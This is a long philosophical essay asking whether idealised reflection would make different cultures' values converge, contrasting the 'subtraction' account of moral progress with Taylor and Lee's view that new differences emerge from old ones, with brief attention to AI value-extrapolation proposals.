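# Would Ideal Reflection Bring the Values of Different Cultures Together?

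## The question and the distinctions it needs

People who grow up in different cultures often rank values differently. Would they still do so if they all knew the relevant facts, reasoned without mistakes and had unlimited time to think? This question belongs partly to metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what moral claims are and what, if anything, makes them true. It is also partly a question about human psychology, but it is hard to study because nobody has ever reflected under such conditions. It also has practical importance because some proposals for advanced AI would have a machine act on the values people would reach after reflection instead of the ones they hold now.

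Suppose two adults, Ruth and Daniel, are each offered the job they have worked towards for years, in a country far from home. Each has ageing parents who will soon need daily care. Ruth grew up among people who rank filial duty first and think a good daughter fits her career around looking after her parents. Daniel grew up among people who rank a self-chosen life first and think parents raise children so that they can leave. Ruth loves her work and Daniel loves his parents, but Ruth concludes that she should stay and Daniel concludes that he should go.

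Some of their disagreement may be about facts. Perhaps Ruth believes that paid carers neglect old people, and Daniel believes that his parents will manage for another ten years. Philosophers have often noticed that moral disputes can rest on factual ones. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, describes two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Would Ruth and Daniel arrive at the same ranking if they knew all the facts and could think for as long as they liked?

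### Values, cultures and reflection

A person's values are the things she treats as mattering for their own sake, and the priority she gives each. Money is not usually a value in this sense, since people want it for what it buys. "Culture" here means roughly what anthropologists mean by it. Charles Taylor and Benjamin Lee, in *Modernity and Difference*, describe a culture as a language and a set of practices that define particular understandings of personhood, social relations, virtues and vices, and the like. On that definition, Ruth and Daniel may differ both in how much importance they attach to the same duty and in their ideas of what a daughter or a son is.

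Idealised reflection is a hypothetical process in which a person or group gains knowledge, time, consistency and freedom from distortion, and revises their values accordingly. Extrapolated values are the values someone would hold at the end of that process, or late in it. Ruth's extrapolated values might be very close to her present ones, or she might barely recognise them.

The best-known account of how such reflection could work is John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. A person begins with her considered judgments, the ones she makes when she is well informed and calm and has nothing to gain from the answer. She looks for general principles that fit and explain those judgments, and where a principle and a judgment clash, she revises one or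 the other until they agree. Ruth might start from the judgment that she must not leave her mother to strangers, and try out the principle that children owe their parents the care they once received. She might then narrow the principle after thinking of a friend whose parents beat him. Reaching a narrow equilibrium would do little more than tidy up her initial opinions, while reaching a wide one would require her to consider every principle she might plausibly accept, the arguments for and against each, and anything relevant from psychology, economics and her other beliefs. Rawls doubted that anyone could finish this, so idealised reflection is, in effect, the wide version carried further than any real person could carry it. He also left open whether a person's moral outlook would shift radically, so the method alone does not predict where Ruth will end up.

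Two positions in metaethics bear on the forecast. Moral realists think some moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes. If one of those truths concerns what grown children owe their parents, Ruth or Daniel could be wrong about it even if everyone alive took the same side.

Moral anti-realists deny that there are such truths. Some think that moral judgments are not attempts to state truths, or that they are such attempts but are never true. Others accept moral facts but think that these depend on us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* compares such facts to a diamond's price, which depends on what people think of the diamond, whereas its chemical composition does not.

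Relativism is often confused with anti-realism, but the two are distinct. Relativists hold that the truth of a moral claim varies with the person or group, and a realist could agree, for instance by believing that the universe objectively assigns different duties to different castes. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) attributes relativism mainly to the thought that I should not fault people whose moral verdicts differ from mine, because I would probably share those verdicts if I had grown up where they did. That thought should give Ruth and Daniel some humility, but it does not show that both are right, since each would also have held different beliefs about astronomy if they had grown up in the twelfth century.

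Neither realism nor anti-realism settles whether Ruth and Daniel would agree. A realist can think that people would keep missing the moral truth, or would see it and not care. An anti-realist can think that humans are similar enough to reach the same views anyway. For readers who find the metaphysics obscure, Forethought suggests making a prediction instead. Would beings with very different starting points, including aliens and AIs, reach the same ethical views under the right conditions? Or would only beings with similar starting points do so, as perhaps all humans have?

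### Four things they might come to agree on

Convergence is the process by which reflection makes different people's values more alike. It comes in degrees, and full convergence leaves no difference that matters for action. Ruth and Daniel could grow more alike in several respects, and agreeing in one does not ensure that they agree in the others.

Ruth and Daniel might agree in their verdicts, giving the same answer whenever someone faces a choice like theirs. This kind of agreement is the easiest to observe, but it is a poor guide to their underlying values. *Bounded Morality* (2026), which treats moral reasoning as computation with limited resources, argues that people with the same values can still reach different verdicts, because one may consider more of those affected while another follows the consequences further into the future. Ruth might think about her brothers, the neighbours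 and the hired nurse, while Daniel thinks about only two people but looks decades ahead. Idealised reflection ought to remove this sort of disagreement, because it removes the limits that produce it.

They might also agree in their reasons, but they need not. Suppose that both decide to stay, Ruth because she owes it to her parents, and Daniel because, having thought it over, he finds that looking after his parents is the life he would choose. Rawls calls a political version of this an overlapping consensus, in which utilitarians, Kantians and religious believers all endorse the same liberal principles, each group on its own grounds. Such agreement is enough for many purposes, but it is fragile when circumstances change. If Daniel stops finding the life rewarding, he loses his reason for staying, while Ruth would still have hers if she came to feel the same way. Forethought describes the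 same fragility on a larger scale. People who think that wellbeing consists in pleasure and people who think it consists in getting what one wants can both support better health care today. But if each group gets the technology to redesign human lives, the lives they design will have less and less in common.

Then there are the weights they give to values they share. Daniel does not think that filial duty counts for nothing, and Ruth does not despise a self-chosen life. Let *w*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a person gives to filial duty, and 1 − *w* the weight that person gives to a self-chosen life. If staying achieves *d* units of good by the standard of duty and costs *s* units by the standard of self-direction, the person stays when

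*wd* > (1 − *w*)*s*, or equivalently *w* > *s* / (*s* + *d*).

When *d* is 2 and *s* is 3, the threshold is 0.6, so Ruth, whose weight is 0.7, stays and Daniel, whose weight is 0.4, leaves. Both then discover that their parents are much frailer than they had thought, and *d* rises to 6. The threshold falls to one third, so both stay. Their verdicts now agree, although their weights have not changed. Real values cannot be measured this neatly, but the example shows that new information can end a disagreement without changing the difference in values behind it. Ruth and Daniel would disagree again in a case with healthier parents or a better job.

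Forethought counts such trade-offs among the "free parameters" of ethics and sees no reason why people who start with different intuitions should all set them the same way, at least if anti-realism is true. The essay's standard for agreement is strict, however. People must agree closely enough to want the same long-run future for civilisation, down to which experiences are most worth having. Ruth and Daniel could fall far short of that standard and still agree about their parents.

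Finally, they might agree or disagree about how to reflect. People have to decide how to resolve their inconsistencies, how much to trust a strong intuition over a simple theory, which arguments should persuade them, and how much they are willing to change. Ruth may think that one reflects well about family by talking with one's family, and that a conclusion that would have shamed her grandmother is probably mistaken. Daniel may think that nobody sees family matters clearly until they have got away from their relatives. Each could follow their own method without making a mistake. A realist can reply that the better method is the one more likely to reach the moral truth. Anti-realists have a harder time explaining what would make either method better, except by the standards of the person using it.

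### Three questions that look like this one

Ruth may not have a single set of extrapolated values, although the discussion so far has assumed that she does. Critics of reflective equilibrium object that two people can use the method properly and reach different results, and that the same person can too. Rawls conceded that there might be no unique equilibrium even for one person, and that the outcome might depend on both her initial judgments and the course of her reflection. If Ruth spent her first years of reflection at her mother's bedside and the next few abroad, she might reach different values than if she did these things in the opposite order.

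Whether one person has a determinate endpoint is a different question from whether two people agree. Ruth and Daniel might each have exactly one endpoint, and the two might be far apart. Or each might have a range of possible endpoints, and the ranges might overlap, so that if they agreed it would be by luck. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests that people whose equilibria differ go back over the steps, find where they diverged, and ask who made the better decision there. If neither can find a fault, Scanlon is prepared to say that both views are equally justified, which he regards as pluralism, not relativism.

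Whether the values of different societies have converged in the past is a separate question from whether they would converge under ideal conditions. Societies have become more alike in some values, but pressure and imitation can cause this as well as insight can. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the United States government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Their disapproval may be sincere, and the change may well have been for the better, but it is not much evidence about what reflection does.

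Lasting disagreement is weak evidence too. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, say that some disputes persist however much education, information and time to think people have. But no one has had more than a few decades of these. Forethought compares people today to walkers who set out from the same spot and have each gone ten metres. They are still close together whichever way they turned, and we can tell very little from their present distance about where they will be after a hundred miles.

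People can also settle a dispute without their values converging. If Ruth and Daniel were married to each other, they might take his job abroad for five years and then move in with her parents. Each would get more of what they care about, and neither would change how they rank duty and freedom. This is a moral trade, an exchange in which parties with different moral views each get more of what their own view values. Leibo and colleagues think that whole societies rest on roughly this kind of arrangement, with courts, legislatures and habits of negotiation holding together people who do not share foundational values. Compromises can last a long time, but they depend on what each side could get without the other. If Daniel's salary became the couple's only income, he might renegotiate the terms.

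### Two predictions, and what depends on them

The subtraction account holds that moral progress consists mainly in shedding false beliefs, biases and confining customs, and that what is left is common to all human beings. It therefore predicts that Ruth's and Daniel's values would converge. The new-differences account predicts that both would change but still differ, because each would be reworking what their own culture gave them.

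Both predictions appear in Taylor and Lee, who reject the idea that losing traditional illusions must bring civilisations together and expect instead that "new differences will emerge from the old". They were writing about modernity, meaning what happens when societies acquire markets, bureaucracies and factories. Extending their view to what Ruth and Daniel would think after a thousand years of undisturbed reflection requires a further argument. The two predictions are also compatible on some points. Verdicts might converge while the reasons for them kept multiplying, and Taylor and Lee allow that some things converge as others diverge.

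If people mean to act on extrapolated values, the answer determines how much it matters whose values they extrapolate. If convergence is full, they could begin with Ruth, Daniel or a stranger and get the same instructions. A Forethought essay points out that if everyone with power would come to understand what is good and want to pursue it, then even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating an excellent future, since he would reason his way to the right values like anybody else. The essay argues against this view, which a surprising number of people who read its drafts apparently held. If people's values still differ after reflection, the result depends heavily on whose values are extrapolated and by what procedure, and those left out have no assurance that they would ever have endorsed it.

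The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 idea that an advanced AI should act on the points where humanity's extrapolated wishes agree. Leibo and colleagues believe that much work on AI alignment relies on an unstated "Axiom of Rational Convergence", and they prefer to assume that disagreement is permanent. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for AI that supports human flourishing, also avoids assuming that flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint.

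Anthropic already faces a smaller version of this problem. In the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave, it writes that it does not want to force Claude's ethics to fit the company's own flaws and mistakes. That is sensible, but it requires some view about which human convictions are mistakes. An article in Lawfare points out that Claude's users live all over the world and that many ethical traditions put family, community or collective harmony before individual autonomy. Ruth might well ask such a system whether to take the job. If its designers have assumed that people would give up a sense of duty like hers after reflection, they have already adopted the subtraction account on her behalf.

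## Moral progress as the removal of error

The label "subtraction" comes from Charles Taylor, who attacks "subtraction stories" in *A Secular Age* (2007), a history of how belief in God became one option among several in the West. People who tell these stories explain the modern world by saying that human beings got free of "certain earlier, confining horizons, or illusions, or limitations of knowledge", and that this revealed a human nature that had been there all along. *Charles Taylor (II)* (2014), a blog post, quotes this passage along with his warning of a "continuing polemic" against such stories. A review in The Christian Century describes one of his targets, the idea that people stop being religious simply because they cast off unscientific ignorance.

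An earlier lecture, *Modernity and the Rise of the Public Sphere* (Taylor 1992), describes an "upbeat" version of this story. In it, people take up science, individual freedom and efficient methods because humans normally value these once superstition no longer stops them. Individualism then needs no separate explanation, because people who no longer believe in God or a sacred social order will look after themselves. Pessimists tell the same story but regret the ending, because they think humanity has lost touch with spiritual truths. Taylor objects that both sides describe the change purely as a loss of old beliefs, and so never consider that modern Westerners might have acquired a new moral ideal.

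Defenders of the view would avoid Taylor's word for it and say that people used to be wrong about some things and discovered their mistakes.

### What the defenders claim

Michael Huemer, a moral realist, makes the case from history in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016). He points out that attitudes to war, torture, slavery, women's suffrage and empire have moved in the same direction over centuries and in nearly every country. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 in recent times, and Huemer thinks one cause is that men used to see many more things as worth killing for. In 1804, for example, the sitting vice president of the United States killed a former Treasury secretary in a duel over disparaging remarks. Huemer calls the direction of change liberal, meaning that people increasingly recognise one another as moral equals,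 respect the dignity of individuals and oppose gratuitous coercion and violence.

Huemer doubts that biology can explain the spread of liberal values. If liberal attitudes helped people to reproduce, they should have spread long before recorded history, and there is no reason to think that American racists suddenly began having fewer children in the 1960s. Culture can change fast enough, but saying that the culture changed only restates what needs explaining. Random drift would not have moved so many attitudes in the same direction. Huemer concludes that liberal values are correct and that people are slowly discovering this, much as they discovered the age of the Earth. Ancient Egyptians and Iroquois told different stories about where the land came from, but astronomers in Egypt, Japan and Venezuela now give the same account.

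In Huemer's account, emotion, upbringing and evolved inclinations distort people's initial moral beliefs. A few people are slightly less biased than their neighbours, and their moral views are a little more accurate, though rarely much more. John Locke, for example, argued that Christians should tolerate other religions but would not tolerate atheists, because he thought that their promises could not bind them. Huemer says that reformers like Locke tend to argue better than their opponents and to hold more influential positions, so opinion shifts towards their views, and the next generation of reformers starts from there. The claim that reformers argue better is the weakest part of this account, because Huemer infers it from the assumption that they are right and offers no study of actual reformers to support it.

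Peter Singer reaches a similar view by asking where moral feelings come from. *The Expanding Circle* argues that altruism began as an evolved drive to protect relatives and community members and grew into a consciously chosen ethic with a much wider reach. Elsewhere, Singer argues that if people favour kin and neighbours because ancestors who did so left more descendants, the strength of that feeling is no evidence that kin and neighbours matter more than strangers. This is a debunking argument, which undermines a belief by showing that its cause had nothing to do with its truth. Huemer thinks such arguments work against belief in group superiority and glorious conquest but fail against belief in the moral equality of persons, because neither genes nor group loyalty would lead us to expect people to hold that belief.

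Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell (2018), in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, partly accept this view, agreeing that people often make progress by dropping a rule that never had any justification. They call such rules "surplus moral constraints", such as bans on lending at interest, on interracial marriage and on homosexual acts. They add that such a rule can go on hurting people long after the law has changed, because their own consciences enforce it.

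Buchanan and Powell reject the idea that an inclusive morality was already part of human nature, hidden beneath people's errors. They observe that for tens or hundreds of thousands of years humans had empathy, could follow norms and disliked inconsistency, yet for nearly all of that time they gave outsiders little or no moral standing. They hypothesize that signs of threat switch on hostility to outsiders. Safety helps morality become more inclusive, but people must also examine the norms they have been following and build institutions around the revised ones. Buchanan and Powell therefore call inclusive morality a "luxury good", which a society can lose if harsh conditions return. They write that the trend towards it was neither inevitable nor "perhaps even probable". If they are right, all humans share an ability to revise their norms, but nobody can tell from that ability alone where its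 use will lead.

### From progress to convergence

To get from a theory of moral progress to a forecast about extrapolated values, one needs something like the following argument.

1. Where cultures differ in their values, the differences rest on false beliefs, bias, self-interest or unexamined custom.
2. Idealised reflection removes all of these.
3. The values that remain are common to all human beings.
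4. Therefore, extrapolated values converge.

Huemer states the argument differently. He predicts that societies will converge over centuries, and he relies on a capacity to grasp moral truths as well as on the removal of bias. There are also other ways to reach the conclusion. Derek Parfit's Convergence Claim, roughly that people would agree in ethics under ideal conditions, does not depend on any account of history. But anyone who thinks of Ruth's sense of duty as a layer that reflection would strip away needs the argument above.

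The claim about a common remainder does not follow directly from the two claims before it. Even if every difference rests on an error, removing the errors may not remove the differences, because "rests on" may mean only that an error caused the value. Suppose a woman takes up fasting because she believes that a god commands it. She later loses the belief, but by then she values the self-control for its own sake. The argument needs a reason to think that values usually disappear along with the mistakes that produced them, or a separate reason to think that the values that survive are the same everywhere.

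"Self-interest" is also ambiguous. It can distort what people believe, and reflection ought to correct that. But a man who knows exactly whom he is harming and prefers the money has made no mistake that more information would fix. Reflection removes his self-interest only if the people who design the process decide it should.

Custom raises a similar problem. If every custom counts as an error, it is easy to believe that cultural differences rest on errors, but hard to see why reflection would remove them all, since people can think about a custom and decide to keep it. If only unexamined customs count, reflection removes the errors by definition, but the differences may survive as examined customs. Either way, anyone defending convergence needs to show that people tend to reject customs when they examine them.

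### Witches, slaves and ageing parents

A villager believes that her neighbour killed two children by cursing them, and she wants the neighbour hanged. A visitor thinks that nobody can kill by cursing. The two could have identical values, down to how much weight they put on a child's life. If the villager became convinced that curses do nothing, she would have no reason left to want the hanging.

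The belief in witches was hard for those who held it to abandon, because their methods of investigation kept confirming it. Huemer describes how interrogators might torture a suspect until she confessed and named other witches, then torture the others to verify their guilt. Reflection with better evidence would break that loop, but it would not settle every disagreement between the villager and the visitor. Medieval law made stealing cabbages and talking back to one's parents capital offences, and a villager who has stopped believing in witches may still disagree with the visitor about punishment, thinking that burning is a fitting punishment for a real murderer.

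Slavery also involved factual errors. Buchanan and Powell note that abolitionists arranged public events where freed slaves could display the rationality that many people denied they had. Slave societies and their successors made this false belief look true, because people with no schooling and only menial work have few chances to show what they can do. Inequality can also blunt sympathy in someone who has the facts right. Buchanan and Powell describe a letter, quoted by Tocqueville, in which an affectionate grandmother in pre-revolutionary France mentions that the authorities have hanged thirteen people from the nearby village after a tax protest. She approves because it will teach others to respect governors and their wives.

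Self-interest can also sustain a practice after the errors used to defend it are gone. A planter could learn that his slaves are as intelligent as he is and suffer as he would, and still keep them because they make him rich. Losing his excuses gives him a reason to free them only if he already cares about them or accepts that their interests count as much as his own. A defender of the subtraction account can reply that nearly everyone does care a little, and that slaveholders would hardly have bothered with theories of natural inferiority if slavery had not troubled their consciences. That seems plausible for Virginia, but less so for societies that took captives openly and thought it glorious, or for Aristotle, who described the just acquisition of slaves as a kind of hunting or war.

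Ruth and Daniel are a harder case still. They know the facts about paid carers and about their parents' health, and neither is exploiting anybody, yet Ruth still ranks filial duty first. It is unclear where the error is, if there is one.

One candidate is the belief that the duty falls mainly on daughters. Ruth has brothers, and the people she grew up with may expect less of them. Buchanan and Powell treat the belief that women should not work independently outside the home as an especially burdensome surplus constraint, partly because it keeps women dependent on men. Suppose reflection removes this error from Ruth's view, and her weight on filial duty falls from 0.7 to 0.55. That is below the 0.6 threshold for staying in the earlier example, so she now takes the job, as Daniel does with his weight of 0.4. She and Daniel still disagree about how much children owe their parents, and she now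 thinks her brothers owe a good deal more than they had supposed.

Partiality may also be an error. Huemer lists the belief that one's own offspring matter more than other people among those that look like evolved biases, and someone might say the same of a special duty to one's parents. But natural selection explains Daniel's concern for his own career at least as well. A thoroughly impartial person in either position might take the job and send most of the salary to whichever old people needed it most. If both reasoned this way, Ruth and Daniel would converge on a view that neither had held.

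Michael Brownstein and Daniel Kelly (2019), reviewing *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, would resist calling that progress. They argue that special concern for family and friends is not corrupt in itself and seems crucial to a good life, and they object that Buchanan and Powell largely leave it out. They cite polling of about 1.5 million people in 166 countries, in which strong social relationships were "virtually necessary" for being very happy. The finding suggests that a reflective person would keep some partiality, though Ruth can't learn from it how much to keep.

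That leaves custom. Ruth learned her ranking from the people around her, and so did Daniel. If each examines what they learned and decides to keep it, nothing in the list of errors applies to either of them. Removing one kind of error at a time gives these results:

| Error removed | Punishing witches | Slavery | Parents or career |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Disagreement about witches ends; disagreement about harsh punishment may remain | The claim that slaves are less rational goes; the master's motive stays | Disputes about carers and health end; the ranking stays |
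| Bias | Unpopular neighbours attract fewer accusations | Masters find it harder to discount suffering | May undermine both rankings at once |
| Self-interest | Little changes, except for accusers who stood to gain | The main motive for defending slavery goes | Weakens Daniel's case only if a career counts as mere self-interest |
| Unexamined custom | Belief in witches loses the support of habit | Slavery stops looking normal | The special burden on daughters may go; both rankings can survive |

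### Did slavery end because people saw that it was wrong?

The historical argument for the subtraction account relies heavily on abolition. People in many societies accepted slavery for most of recorded history, and it is now illegal in every country. Huemer argues that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time, so people were likely to come to recognize slavery as seriously unjust. Since people also tend to abolish what they regard as seriously unjust, abolition was predictable. This explanation does not require injustice itself to act as a force on people.

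Historians usually give more specific explanations. Christopher Leslie Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006), a study of the origins of British abolitionism, starts from the fact that people in Britain had expressed dislike of slavery long before anyone organised against it. A change in moral opinion therefore cannot by itself explain the campaign of the 1780s. Brown argues that the American Revolution played a large part. Each side accused the other of hypocrisy about slavery, and after losing the colonies many Britons wanted to show that their empire had some moral worth, so opposing the slave trade became politically valuable. Without that crisis, Brown argues, a successful campaign was far from assured.

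Huemer replies to histories of this type, although his example is the United States. Lincoln issued the Emancipation Proclamation to help win the Civil War, and Huemer accepts that this explains, in a sense, why most American slaves became free. He then asks why a similar chain of accidents should have led to abolition in every country. He adds that women's suffrage, democracy and the rejection of torture advanced in the same centuries, which would be a further coincidence if each had its own local causes.

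How much of a coincidence it would be depends on whether countries acted independently. Huemer plots abolition dates for 49 of them. If each had decided by tossing a coin, the chance that all 49 would abolish slavery would be about one in 560 trillion. If the other 48 had followed the first, it would be one in two. The truth lies somewhere between these two cases, but the countries clearly influenced one another. Britain used its navy and treaties to press other states to give up the slave trade. Buchanan and Powell cite research finding that human rights norms in general spread through coercion and acculturation as well as persuasion. Mutual influence also helps explain why several liberal causes advanced together, because the powerful countries that others copied or obeyed had adopted several of them.

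Huemer may also overstate how uniform the trend has been. He finds it hard to think of an issue on which attitudes moved the other way. But according to *The Narrowing Circle (Gwern)*, a summary of an essay by Gwern, some groups have gained moral standing, some have lost it, and some have gone back and forth. If so, part of the apparent expansion of the moral circle is a change in which groups people care about.

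The contingency of abolition undermines the inference from "slavery ended nearly everywhere" to "reflection leads nearly everyone to reject it". It doesn't show that an informed and reflective slaveholder would have kept his slaves. Brown's argument is about why people organised and won, and people can believe for generations that something is wrong without doing anything about it. His starting point even supports the subtraction account a little. If many people who owned no plantation disliked slavery before they could gain any credit for saying so, then perhaps the dislike comes easily to those who have no stake in it.

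The campaigners also needed things that correcting a false belief could not give them. Brownstein and Kelly argue that British abolitionism only looks like an overnight success, and that it drew on norms, informal institutions and ideas that cultures had accumulated over thousands of generations. Petitioning Parliament, for example, required a parliament and an established practice of petitioning. If moral insight depends on similar inheritances, then people who reflect from different inheritances may not find the same insights easy to reach.

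### Is enough left to settle a ranking?

Suppose reflection removes every error Ruth and Daniel have made. They already agreed that parents and a self-chosen life both matter, but removing their errors does not determine how much of one to give up for the other.

*Beyond the Expanding Circle*, an essay on moral progress, distinguishes the width of a moral circle, which is who gets any moral standing at all, from its depth, which is how much weight their interests get. Two people can include the same beings and treat them very differently. The best historical examples of error removal are mostly about width, as when people admit that slaves or foreigners count. Ruth and Daniel agree about who counts but disagree about how much weight to give each being's interests.

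A realist can answer that removing bias lets people see moral truths, rather than just leaving them with the wants they share. Huemer assumes that humans can gain ethical knowledge without observation, through the same capacity they use in mathematics. If so, there might be a correct weight for filial duty, but his historical evidence does not show what it is. The liberalism on which he thinks societies are converging is a very broad orientation, which he says nearly every ethicist today shares. It is compatible with Ruth staying, if she freely decides to, and with Daniel leaving.

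An anti-realist has to find the weights of different values in human nature. Most people want company, love their parents and like some control over their own lives, so they do share some values. But even siblings want these things to different degrees, and Forethought counts these weights among the free parameters of ethics.

The defender can retreat to the more modest claim that reflection would bring agreement about what to stop doing. Huemer comes close to this in saying that we may not quite know how we ought to act, but do know that we should not hold slaves, torture suspects for confessions or attack people to steal their land. The modest claim fits the cases much better than the ambitious one. It would also matter a great deal to anyone who planned to act on extrapolated values, because shared prohibitions would rule out many terrible futures, though they would not settle which of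 the remaining futures to choose.

### Is the remainder one culture's outlook?

Taylor suspects that people who expect other cultures to shed their illusions and converge also expect that those cultures "will end up looking like us". Daniel learned his ranking from a culture, as Ruth did, but he thinks that without custom she would be a woman choosing her own life. Taylor and Lee describe this assumption well when they say that believers in convergence picture the modern individual as "always already there", ready to emerge once tradition is removed.

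Taylor suggests that people miss this because nothing makes a change look so clearly right as saying that we "came to see" something. If modern individualism is instead one moral vision among others, as his theory of cultural change implies, then its supporters have to compare it with its rivals, which takes much longer.

Buchanan and Powell acknowledge that they take their examples of surplus constraints for granted because they assume a broadly liberal perspective. That assumption is legitimate in a book about how progress happens, but using their list as evidence that reflection leads to liberal values would be circular.

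Defenders can reply that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Taylor accepts this for physics, which grew up in the West but has, he thinks, established its validity. Huemer also proposes testing a belief, without reference to the West, by considering whether we would expect people to hold it, given their genes and group loyalties, even if it were false. A master's belief in his own superiority does badly on this test, because we would expect masters to hold it anyway, while the belief that all persons are moral equals does much better.

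The test helps with slavery but barely helps with Ruth and Daniel. If anything, it counts against Daniel, because his ranking lets him do what he wants, while Ruth's means losing work she loves. That doesn't prove her right, since the people who taught her to put parents first were often parents themselves. But it means a defender cannot assume that the test will always cast suspicion on the traditional view.

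Buchanan and Powell are more cautious. They argue that even if the valid norms are whatever an ideal procedure of reasoning would produce, people always reason in less than ideal conditions, so their guesses about the result are speculative. They recommend improving those conditions instead, by getting the facts, correcting for known biases and letting people whom inequality has silenced argue on equal terms. Someone who follows this advice can keep removing both Ruth's and Daniel's errors, one at a time, without claiming to know what will be left.

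## How new differences can emerge from old ones

Besides losing mistaken beliefs, people can take up practices and ideals they never had before. When a country builds factories, people whose families always farmed side by side have to work out what they owe to parents who now live three hundred miles away. They usually start from ideas they already have and change them as they go. Taylor and Lee think that successful modernisation generally works like this, and that societies with different pasts will therefore become different kinds of modern society.

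### Two kinds of theory

Taylor distinguished acultural from cultural theories of modernity in his 1992 lecture, and returned to the distinction in *Two Theories of Modernity* (1995) and in the draft with Lee. An acultural theory describes modernity as a change that any culture could undergo. Someone who holds one might say that learning to think scientifically, or moving to cities, weakens the influence of custom wherever it happens. A cultural theory describes modernity as the rise of one new culture among others, with its own ideas of what a person is and what makes a life good. On this view, modern Europe differs from medieval Europe much as medieval Europe differed from China.

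The sociologist Max Weber offered theories of both kinds. On at least one reading, his account of "rationalisation" describes a steady process that goes on in every culture. But he also gave a cultural explanation of modern capitalism, tracing it partly to the particular religious and moral concerns of Protestants.

Taylor thinks that acultural theories lead people to expect convergence. He describes the acultural operation as "a general function which can take any specific culture as its input", but a function can preserve the differences between its inputs. Adding 10 to 3 and to 5 gives 13 and 15, which are still 2 apart, while multiplying each by 0 gives 0. An acultural theorist should therefore expect full convergence only if modernisation works like multiplying by 0 and removes whatever made the cultures differ. The subtraction account adds that assumption.

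Because Taylor accepts modern physics, he objects to acultural theories only when people rely on them alone. People who do so treat everything that arrived together in Europe as a single "Enlightenment package", so they expect any society that takes up physics and factories to become less religious too. They also overlook some changes in their own outlook because they assume that people have always been that way. One of Taylor's examples is the contrast between inward and outward. Daniel may think of his ambitions as coming from inside him and of his parents' claims as coming from outside. If people in his culture had to invent that division, Ruth may simply have grown up with another one.

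### How an adaptation comes about

In Taylor and Lee's account, the process begins with pressure from outside. They call the growth of a market-industrial economy and of a bureaucratic state "in a sense irresistible." A society that manages neither change, and finds no good substitute, falls so far behind its rivals that one of them takes it over and forces the changes on it anyway. Taylor and Lee are less sure that popular rule is irresistible in the same way.

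The new institutions then need people with new habits. A tax office works badly if its clerks excuse their cousins from paying, and an entrepreneur has to be willing to do business with people her family has never met. A government can set up a tax office by decree, but a decree won't make clerks think it shameful to favour a cousin. To acquire these habits, people need some loyalty, story or form of training that they already take seriously and can extend to the new work.

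People have to modify the resources they find in their own tradition before those resources can support new practices. Taylor calls this creative adaptation. Suppose that in Ruth's country a son's wife used to look after his parents in the house they all shared, but this stops being possible when young people leave for the cities. Families might decide that sending money home counts as care, or have siblings take turns, and employers might start to grant leave when a parent falls ill. Daniel's country might raise taxes and build nursing homes. Old people would be fed and washed in both countries, but in Ruth's country their children would still be responsible for it.

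The two systems are functionally equivalent, meaning they meet the same need in different ways. Taylor and Lee rely heavily on this idea, suggesting, for instance, that families, clans or castes in some countries may do what the welfare state does around the North Atlantic. Outside pressure requires a society to meet the need but leaves open how it does so. The political theorist Sudipta Kaviraj, cited in Fourie's *Does modernity still matter?* (2010), compares modernising to learning a new language while keeping one's original accent and habits of thought.

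### Copying and patchwork

Taylor and Lee give two reasons why a society wouldn't just copy a country that has already succeeded, though they don't clearly separate them. The first is that reformers want to avoid what happened to the aboriginal peoples whom outside powers took over and remade, and wholesale copying comes too close to that. Reformers would therefore dislike copying even if it worked. The second is that a society has to adopt the version it has the cultural resources to support, and it would lack those resources for a copy.

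Reformers can also change too little. Taylor and Lee borrow the word "patchwork" from Rajeev Bhargava for attempts to add powerful new practices to a way of life while keeping the rest of it the same. After the Opium War, for example, the Chinese government proposed, roughly, to adopt Western technology and keep Chinese culture. Taylor and Lee think this had little chance of working, because markets and bureaucracies nearly always require new kinds of discipline and new ideas about what a person can do on her own initiative. Their account therefore offers little to people who want to leave a tradition as it is.

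The case against copying is weaker than the case against patchwork. The sociologist Volker Schmidt (2004), in *Multiple Modernities or Varieties of Modernity?*, notes that Japan at first modelled its welfare state to some extent on Germany's. Hong Kong's owes something to colonial rulers who tried out ideas there that they could not get adopted at home. Taylor and Lee could answer that people changed these imports in using them, which is probably true. But they also say that a creative adaptation differs from culture to culture "by definition". If every successful import counts as an adaptation because it succeeded, no example could show that copying works.

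### What the examples show

Taylor and Lee's example of outside pressure is Japan. In the Meiji era, which began in 1868, Japanese leaders saw what had happened to Asian societies that had not modernised, and they decided to change before anyone could force them to. Japan came to share an industrial economy and a bureaucratic state with the West. It is harder to say what stayed different, because Taylor and Lee write of "a Japanese modernity" but say only that Japan has its own entrepreneurial culture. The case is good evidence that pressure can start the process, but we can't learn much from it about the later steps.

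They use two religious conversions to support the claim that a starting point affects the result. People in the Roman Empire who became Christians brought Greek philosophy with them, and it shaped Christianity deeply. But later Christians with no Greek past adopted the religion with that philosophy already in it, so what had once set the Greeks apart became common to many peoples. A starting point can therefore shape where everyone ends up without making them end up in different places.

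Islam in Indonesia, which Taylor and Lee say is rather unlike Islam elsewhere, is a better example for their purpose. Indonesians converted after the fourteenth century. If Taylor and Lee are right, one religion took different forms among peoples with different pasts. Muslims everywhere still share much of their religion, and they don't treat what they share as a need that could be met in some other way. An Indonesian village could not replace the Qur'an with another book because it would serve the same purpose. Since converts accept particular teachings, conversion can make people's values more alike than industrialisation necessarily does.

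Business comes closest to pure functional equivalence. According to Taylor and Lee, entrepreneurs in Japan, Chinese societies, Indian merchant castes and the West have different cultures, and their firms differ in size, procedure and what makes people trust one another. A small firm run by relatives and a large one that relies on contracts can converge on selling cloth profitably, but a young woman in the family firm may go on thinking that relatives have a special claim on her, partly because her living depends on it.

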